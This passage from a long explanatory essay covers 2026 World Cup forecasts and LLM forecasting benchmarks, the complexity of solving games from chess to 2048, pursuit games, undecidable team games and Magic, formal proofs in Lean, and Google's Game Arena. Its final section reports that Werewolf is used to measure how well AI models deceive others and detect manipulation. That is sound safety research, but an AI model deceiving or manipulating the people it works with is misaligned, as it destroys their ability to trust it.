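Spain won the 2026 World Cup by beating Argentina 1–0 in the final with a goal in the 106th minute (PBS News, *PHOTOS*, 2026). A group led by researchers in Innsbruck and Dortmund had made Spain the favourite, but with only a 14.5% chance. The group put England and France next at 12.4% each, then Germany at 11.2%, and gave Argentina 8.2% (University of Innsbruck, 2026).

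Other forecasts were partly right or wrong. The University of Liverpool's *Is it Euro 2024 all over again?* (2026) predicted that Spain would beat England in the final. The University of Portsmouth's *Computer model predicts England as favourites for the 2026 FIFA World Cup* (2026) describes a simulation that favoured England.

Whether the favourite wins a single tournament doesn't show whether a forecasting model is good. According to the Technical University of Munich (TUM), the leading forecast made France the favourite for the 2024 European Championship, with a 19.2% chance, and Brazil the favourite for the 2022 World Cup, with about 15%. Neither won. If those probabilities were right, we would expect such favourites to win about one tournament in six.

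A run of correct predictions can also be luck. *El modelo matemático que acertó tres campeones del mundo falla* (Jaramillo Palacio, 2026) reports that a German economist's model correctly predicted the world champions of 2014, 2018 and 2022, but that several of its predictions for 2026 had failed by 1 July. If a forecaster has a 15% chance of picking each champion, the chance of picking three in a row is about one in 300, so at least one of several hundred forecasters is likely to do it.

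The tournament's 104 individual matches provide a better test. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) compares betting odds with forecasts by four AI chatbots that could search the web. Counting draws and ignoring extra time, the most likely outcome according to the odds happened in 68.3% of matches. The chatbots' accuracy ranged from 65.4% to 68.3%.

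Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a forecast was, so researchers also use the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. If a forecast gives 60%, 25% and 15%, and the first team wins, the score is 0.4² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.245. Lower is better, and a forecast that gives each result a one-third chance always scores 0.667. The odds averaged 0.469, slightly better than the best chatbot at 0.471. All four chatbots predicted the same result in 92% of matches, and their probabilities closely followed the odds.

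*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on the same matches. Six of them predicted the right result 61% to 64% of the time and the exact score 12% to 15% of the time. Searching the web improved the Brier score by only 0.023. Bookmakers' final odds scored 0.498, and the best model, with web search two hours before each match, scored 0.497. The odds did worse than in the test by Ding and colleagues because the two studies used odds collected from different sources and at different times. This difference in the odds' scores is larger than most of the differences between the models, so neither test establishes which forecaster is best.

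The two sets of odds had Brier scores 30% and 25% lower than a forecast that gives each result a probability of one third. These reductions are close to the predictable share that Heuer found, though the measures differ and World Cup teams vary more in strength than Bundesliga teams.

Favourites also won more often at the tournament than the odds implied. Teams with about a 62% chance according to the odds won 78% of the time. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made a profit of $1,041, although the bookmakers' margin normally makes this strategy lose money. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that the favourites on a prediction market won in 35 of 44 cases, covering 12 group winners and 32 knockout matches. The surprises included Norway's 2–1 win over Brazil, which none of the four chatbots had predicted.

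### Can a program play well without a solution?

People can play football very well without searching a game tree, and a program doesn't need perfect calculation to play well either. Chess engines, Pluribus in six-player poker and Ataraxos in Stratego all beat the best humans at games that nobody has solved. The obstacles in open play rule out a proven solution with present methods, but they don't rule out a strong robot team or useful advice for a human one.

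The programs that succeeded in other games could practise the real game on a computer. Ataraxos learned from about 160 million games of Stratego, all played under the same rules as its match against Niemeijer. At 380 matches a season, the Premier League would need about 420,000 years to play that many. A football program therefore has to learn mostly from a simulator, or from a small number of recorded matches in which nobody tried the moves it might recommend.

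The approach is working for robots. B-Human's trained movements helped it win on a real pitch against teams with the same machines, and no one had to write an exact model of a fall or a tackle. But a robot team can measure its own joints and repeat a movement thousands of times, and its opponents so far have been other robots.

There is much less evidence that a program can improve the decisions of human professionals in open play. The possession-value tests show that a model's probabilities match past results on average, but not that a team would score more goals by following the model. To find out, a club would have to use the advice in some matches and not in others. If the advice were worth a tenth of a goal per match, then given Heuer's estimate of chance, the difference would stand out clearly from luck only after about 4,300 matches, half with the advice and half without. That is more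 than 110 Premier League seasons for one club.

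## Which properties make a game resist search

Open play in football combines nearly every difficulty found in the other games. The table compares the games covered so far.

| Game | Positions | View | Moves | Sides | Exact model | Best result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 | Full | In turn | Two players | Yes | Strong solution |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | Full | In turn | Two players | Yes | Weak solution |
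| Othello | 10^28 | Full | In turn | Two players | Yes | Weak solution |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10^44 | Full | In turn | Two players | Yes | Exact tables for up to seven pieces |
| Go | 2.1 × 10^170 | Full | In turn | Two players | Yes | Solutions for boards of up to 30 points |
| Limit hold'em | 3.2 × 10^17 | Partial | In turn | Two players | Yes | Almost exact solution |
| No-limit hold'em | Over 10^160 decision points | Partial | In turn | Two players | Yes | Wins against specialists |
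| Stratego | 10^115 | Partial | In turn | Two players | Yes | Win against a four-time world champion |
| StarCraft II | Not counted | Partial | Simultaneous | Two players | Yes | Rating above 99.8% of ranked players |
| Penalty kick | One, with two choices each | Full | Simultaneous | Two players | No | Equilibrium based on estimates |
| Fourth down | 101 situations | Full | One team decides | Two teams | No | Best choices based on estimates |
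| Corner kick | Continuous | Full at the kick | Simultaneous | Two teams | No | Suggestions that experts preferred |
| Football in open play | Continuous | Partial | Simultaneous | Two teams | No | Estimates of a position's value |

The hardest games combine several of these difficulties, so the table alone does not show how much each one matters. Games with only one or two of them are better tests of a single difficulty's effect.

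### What exponential growth proves about chess

In the table, chess differs from checkers only in its number of positions and in how far researchers have got in solving it. Size alone can therefore prevent a game from being solved, at least for now.

Complexity theory studies how quickly the work needed to solve a game grows as the game gets larger. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein considered chess on an n × n board, with more pieces on larger boards. They proved that any method that can work out the winner of every position takes exponential time on some of them.

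This theorem does not establish how hard the game is to solve on the ordinary board, where n is always 8. A method that took 2^n seconds would finish an 8 × 8 board in about four minutes, but a 100 × 100 board would take 4 × 10^22 years. A method that took 10^30 × n² seconds would count as efficient because n² grows slowly, but nobody could use it on any board. On a board of fixed size, a program could even answer at once from a table of precomputed answers, but the theorem does not bound the time needed to build that table.

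The theorem also concerns the hardest positions on each board, and the opening may not be one of them. In Hex, for example, it is very hard to work out who wins from an arbitrary position on a large board, but the first player wins from the empty board at every size. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's proof also depends on games that can last an exponential number of moves. Under the fifty-move rule, games must end much sooner because captures and pawn moves eventually run out.

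In *Constraint Logic*, Demaine and Hearn sort games by the number of players, what the players can see and whether the number of moves is limited. Each entry in the table below is a complexity class, a set of problems that need similar resources as they grow.

| Type of game | Limited length | Unlimited length | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choices | P | PSPACE | Conway's Game of Life on a finite grid |
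| One player | NP | PSPACE | Peg solitaire (limited), Sokoban (unlimited) |
| Two players who see everything | PSPACE | EXPTIME | Othello and Hex (limited), chess and checkers (unlimited) |
| Two teams with private information | NEXPTIME | Undecidable | A hand of bridge (limited) |

A problem is in P if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n². For problems in NP, the same limit applies to checking a proposed solution, though finding one may take far longer. PSPACE limits memory in the same way but does not limit time. EXPTIME allows exponential time to solve a problem, and NEXPTIME allows exponential time just to check a proposed solution. No method solves every case of an undecidable problem, however long it runs.

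These complexity classes are a poor guide to which games researchers can solve in practice. Chess and checkers are both in EXPTIME, but researchers have solved only checkers. The proof for Othello required a much larger search than the one for checkers, even though Othello is in PSPACE, which looks easier.

In a later note, Fraenkel rejected the usual explanation that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves. He pointed out that Nim can have more and still has an easy winning strategy, and he asked whether chess might have one that nobody has found.

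### Chance without an opponent

The video game 2048 has a single player, who sees the whole board. The player slides numbered tiles across a grid. When two equal tiles meet, they merge into one tile with their sum, and the player scores that many points. After each slide, a new tile appears in a random empty cell. It is a 2 nine times out of ten and otherwise a 4.

Kaneko and Yamashita (2025), in *Strongly Solving 2048₄ₓ₃*, solved 2048 on a 4 × 3 board, one row smaller than the original. They computed the value of all 1,152,817,492,752 positions. A perfect player who starts with two 2s scores 50,724.26 points on average. Starting with a 2 and a 4 lowers that average by about 3.6 points.

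To handle chance, backward induction only needs to average over the random results. Suppose a slide in 2048 leaves one empty cell, which the game fills with a 2 (90% of the time) or a 4 (10%). If perfect play then earns another 1,000 points on average after a 2 and 600 after a 4, the slide is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 600 = 960 points, plus any points from merging tiles. The player picks the slide with the highest total.

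The computation was manageable because sliding and merging never change the sum of the tiles, while each new tile adds 2 or 4. No position can therefore come up twice in a game, and the program could group positions by sum and work through the groups in order. Each group has at most 298 million positions, so a few groups at a time fitted into memory. Listing the positions took about 25 hours on a 16-core processor, and calculating their values took another 40.

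Chance makes it harder to skip branches. A chess program can reject a move once it finds one strong reply by the opponent, but in 2048 a single unlucky tile doesn't rule out a slide, because the other possible tiles may bring the average back up. Kaneko and Yamashita note that this rules out alpha-beta search.

The ordinary 4 × 4 game is too large to solve by the same method. The 3 × 3 version has only 48,713,519 positions, so each of the three cells added to make the 4 × 3 version multiplied the number by about 29. At that rate, the 4 × 4 board would have nearly 10^18 positions.

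### Continuous movement in one dimension and in 94

Some games with infinitely many positions have exact solutions. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs began studying pursuit games, in which one player chases another, at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s.

In a simple example, a pursuer runs at 8 metres per second and an evader at 6. They start 10 metres apart on an endless field, and both can turn instantly. If the pursuer always runs straight at the evader, the gap shrinks by at least 2 metres every second, whatever the evader does. The evader can keep it from shrinking any faster than 2 metres per second by running directly away. With perfect play, the chase therefore lasts exactly five seconds.

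Isaacs also studied a game a little more like football, in which an attacker tries to get as close as possible to a target before a defender catches them. Both run at the same speed, so the attacker can be first to any point closer to the attacker than to the defender. Both players should therefore run to the point nearest the target that is equally far from both of them. If the attacker is 20 metres from the target and the defender stands directly between them, 10 metres from the target, the attacker gets no closer than 15 metres.

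In his best-known game, the homicidal chauffeur, a fast car that turns slowly chases a pedestrian who can change direction instantly. Two numbers describe the position, because only the pedestrian's location as seen from the car matters. Even so, the solution divides the plane into regions that require different manoeuvres. Sometimes the car must first drive away from the pedestrian to make room to turn.

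Most games with more dimensions have no known formula for their value, so researchers approximate it on a grid. Each additional number needed to describe the position multiplies the number of grid points.

| Game | Numbers in a position | Grid points with 100 values for each number |
|---|---|---|
| Straight chase | 1 | 100 |
| Car and pedestrian | 2 | 10,000 |
| One attacker and one defender, with velocities | 8 | 10^16 |
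| Two attackers, one defender and a ball, with velocities | 18 | 10^36 |
| Football | 94 | 10^188 |

At one byte per point, the table for one attacker and one defender would take more than 500 times the space of the seven-piece Syzygy tables for chess. Making the grid twice as fine would multiply the table's size by 2^8 = 256. For football, the factor would be 2^94, or about 2 × 10^28. A fine grid can be necessary where the best manoeuvre changes suddenly, as it is when a defender only just reaches a pass.

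### Simultaneous moves and Shapley's stochastic games

A penalty kick ends after the kicker and goalkeeper each make one choice. In open play, each pair of choices leads to a new situation in which both sides choose again. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that such games, which he called stochastic games, still have a value.

Suppose an attacker and a defender each choose left or right at the same moment, with the following results.

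| | Defender goes left | Defender goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker goes left | The attack ends | Goal |
| Attacker goes right | Goal | Half the time they face the same situation again, otherwise the attack ends |

Let v be the attacker's chance of scoring when both sides play perfectly. The bottom right entry is v/2, so the table needed to calculate v already contains v. Shapley's method starts with a guess for v. If the guess is 0, the four entries are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the value of the table is 0.5. Using 0.5 as the next guess gives 0.571, and the next two rounds give 0.583 and 0.585. The values converge to 2 − √2, or about 0.586, with each player going left 41.4% of the time.

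The method works because the players face the same situation again at most half the time, so each round at least halves the error in the guess. Shapley proved that it works with any finite number of positions and moves, as long as the game has some chance of ending at every step. As in chess, each player can ignore how the position came about. The main difference from chess is that the best strategy may have to be mixed.

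In Shapley's model, both players see the current position. If both football teams do too, the obstacle to search in open play is the size of the tables, not that they move at once.

### Teammates who cannot share what they know

A game is much harder to solve when it combines teams with private information than when it has only one of the two. Limit hold'em has hidden cards, but it has been solved almost exactly for one player on each side. Teams make no difference if everyone sees everything, because teammates can agree on a plan in advance and then act as one player.

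Peterson and Reif studied such games in *Multiple-person alternation* (1979) and claimed that some are undecidable, meaning that no program can work out, for every game of this type, whether a team can force a win. Demaine and Hearn later proved this for games with a finite number of positions and two teammates against one opponent.

That is surprising, because backward induction always finishes when the number of positions is finite, but it assumes that the players know which position they are in. A single player with hidden information can keep a list of the positions that are still possible, and there are only finitely many such lists. A team member also has to consider what a teammate has seen and will conclude from it, so the best move may depend on the whole history of the game, which can grow without limit.

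The proof works like questioning two suspects in separate rooms. The teammates claim that a computation eventually stops, and each must recite it from the beginning, one symbol at a time. The opponent decides when each of them continues, and can secretly let one get exactly one step ahead of the other. The rules then require the later step to follow from the earlier one, which can be checked by remembering only a few symbols. Neither teammate knows when a check is under way, so neither can risk a false symbol. The team can therefore force a win only if the computation stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide whether every computation stops, a question known as the halting problem.

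Peterson and Reif's version had a gap. If the players take turns in a fixed order, each teammate knows how far the other has got, and the one who is behind can recite nonsense without being caught. Demaine and Hearn closed the gap by making each teammate recite two copies of the computation. On every turn, the opponent tells each of them privately which copy to continue.

In such games, a program can still eventually confirm that a team has a forced win if one exists, according to *Toward a General Theory of Motion Planning Complexity* (2018). If none exists, the program may run forever, and nobody watching can tell whether it is about to finish.

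### From team video games to real sport

*Cooperating in Video Games?* (Coulombe and Lynch, 2018) extended the result to generalised versions of Team Fortress 2, Super Smash Bros. Brawl and Mario Kart. It uses specially designed maps in which one player, the runner, moves through a maze, and the runner's location records the state of the game. Two teammates who cannot see each other choose which gates open for the runner, while opponents influence the routes these teammates can take. Deciding whether the runner's team can force a win is then as hard as the halting problem.

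These proofs assume that maps and teams can be as large as necessary and that teammates can communicate only through their actions in the game. The Team Fortress 2 proof also assumes that the match has no time limit. For Super Smash Bros., Coulombe and Lynch also assumed that the background music drowns out the characters' sounds.

Teammates in real games can usually talk. *Characterizing the Decidability of Finite State Automata Team Games with Communication* (Coulombe and Lynch, 2022) analyzes how much this helps in a simple game. In each round, the opponent reveals one bit to each teammate, and each teammate answers with one bit. If the teammates can also send each other one bit before they answer, both know everything. A program can then determine whether the team has a winning plan by trying every plan, although a game with only ten positions has up to 4^40, or about 10^24, plans. A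 program can also determine this if one teammate tells the other everything and hears nothing back.

If each teammate sends less than one bit per round on average, the problem is undecidable again. The rules can require each player to repeat bits that only the other has seen, which uses up the team's messages. A player who uses a message for anything else risks losing immediately.

Football does not meet the assumptions of these proofs. A match has a time limit, and team games of limited length are decidable. The number of players and the size of the pitch are also fixed, whereas undecidability applies only to infinite families of games. For any single game, the answer is either yes or no, even if nobody knows which. The proofs also require exact rules and concern guaranteed wins, and no plan in football can guarantee a goal.

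Footballers can shout and point, but they see far more than they can communicate. In the simple game, a teammate has only one new bit of information to report each round.

Team games are also hard when their length is limited. Demaine and Hearn's table puts them in NEXPTIME, while two-player games of limited length in which both players see the whole position are in PSPACE. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (2026) describes another difficulty, which arises when teammates choose their random moves independently. It constructs a game that two teammates can win more than three-quarters of the time only if a given network contains a group of k points all linked to each other. Nobody knows a fast way to find such groups in every large network.

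### Magic: a card game with no largest position

Before 2019, researchers knew of no undecidable game that people play. One candidate was Rengo Kriegspiel, a team version of Go in which players see only their own stones. The first confirmed case was Magic: The Gathering, a card game usually for two players.

Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) showed how to build a Turing machine from *Magic* cards. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A row of creatures can serve as the tape. Each creature's type, such as Elf or Rhino, stands for a symbol, and its toughness records its distance from the place where the machine is reading.

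At each step, the rules force one player to cast a spell that lowers every creature's toughness by two for that turn. This kills only the creature at the reading place. Its death triggers one of 36 cards that contain the machine's program, and that card creates a creature representing the new symbol. Further spells adjust the toughness of the other creatures, which has the same effect as moving the tape. The first player wins if the computation stops, and the game is a draw if it never does.

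Although neither player has any choices left and the position involves no chance or hidden information, no program can predict the result of every position of this kind. For example, the machine could test the even numbers above 2 one by one and stop if it found one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says that no such number exists, so the first player would win if the conjecture is false, and the game would be a draw if it is true.

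Magic can contain a machine like this because the number of creatures and their toughness can grow without limit, whereas chess has a fixed number of squares. A player who draws the right cards can set up the machine with a tournament-legal 60-card deck, though it takes a long time.

A follow-up with the same main title, *Magic* (2020), shows that perfect play is at least as hard as deciding whether any given statement of arithmetic is true. Even a computer that could solve the halting problem could not always play perfectly. These results concern contrived positions and do not prevent a program from playing ordinary games of Magic well.

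### Unlimited moves with an exact judge

Football has an agreed score but no exact model of what leads to a goal. Many open-ended tasks, such as writing a good essay, lack even an agreed score. Mathematical proof also offers unlimited choices, but a computer can check the result exactly.

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a computer language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Searching for such a proof is like a game for one player. The position is the list of statements still to prove, a move applies a rule or an earlier theorem, and the player wins when the list is empty. In a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n, one move is to split the problem into even n and odd n. The player must then prove both cases, just as a solution of checkers must answer every reply the opponent could make.

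OpenAI notes in an article on formal mathematics that a proof has infinitely many possible moves at each step, because a move can introduce any new mathematical expression. In Go, a player has at most 361 points to choose from. A program cannot list every possible proof step, so it needs a neural network to suggest promising ones. A useless suggestion wastes search time, but the proof checker Lean will not accept a false proof.

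Google DeepMind's program AlphaProof learned to find proofs in Lean in this way. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues modelled it on AlphaZero (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025) reports that it reached silver-medal level on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

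Programs have since produced much longer proofs. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a multi-year project to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, initially assuming results known by about the 1980s. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, completed the project in eleven days and produced about fourteen million lines of verified code. The theorem already had a proof, and the project put it into a form that a computer can check, so nobody has to read all fourteen million lines.

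*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translates research papers into Lean. It completed all seven target theorems from two papers, covering four problems posed by Paul Erdős, with 302 intermediate results and final theorems in total. AI had helped discover the original proofs, and *LeanMarathon* argues that a machine check is especially important in such cases. The system received the exact statements to prove in a separate file, which matters because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended.

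An exact judge also has no errors for a search to exploit, unlike the model that guided Kang's search for better corners.

Searching for a formal proof is still not easy. A program that tries every possible sequence of steps will eventually find a proof if one exists, but if none exists it may run forever, as in the team games.

### Why Google added poker and Werewolf to chess

Game Arena is a public platform on which general-purpose AI models play games against each other. Google DeepMind launched it with the data science site Kaggle in 2025, starting with chess. In February 2026 it added two-player no-limit hold'em and Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them.

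*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) explains why Google DeepMind chose chess, poker and Werewolf. Chess tests planning, but players can see the whole board, while people making real decisions rarely have complete information. Poker tests how well a model handles uncertainty and risk, since it has to infer its opponent's cards and allow for luck. Werewolf tests communication and negotiation, which AI assistants need when they work with people or other AI systems.

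Kelly also gives a safety reason for including Werewolf. A model has to play both as a villager, who looks for the truth, and as a werewolf, who deceives the others. Researchers can therefore measure how well it detects manipulation and how well it manipulates, without the risks of real-world testing.

Poker has hidden cards and chance, which chess lacks, but its players still choose from a short list of legal moves. Werewolf also has teams with private information, and its players argue their case in ordinary language. A move can therefore be anything a player might say, although the rules still define exactly who has won.
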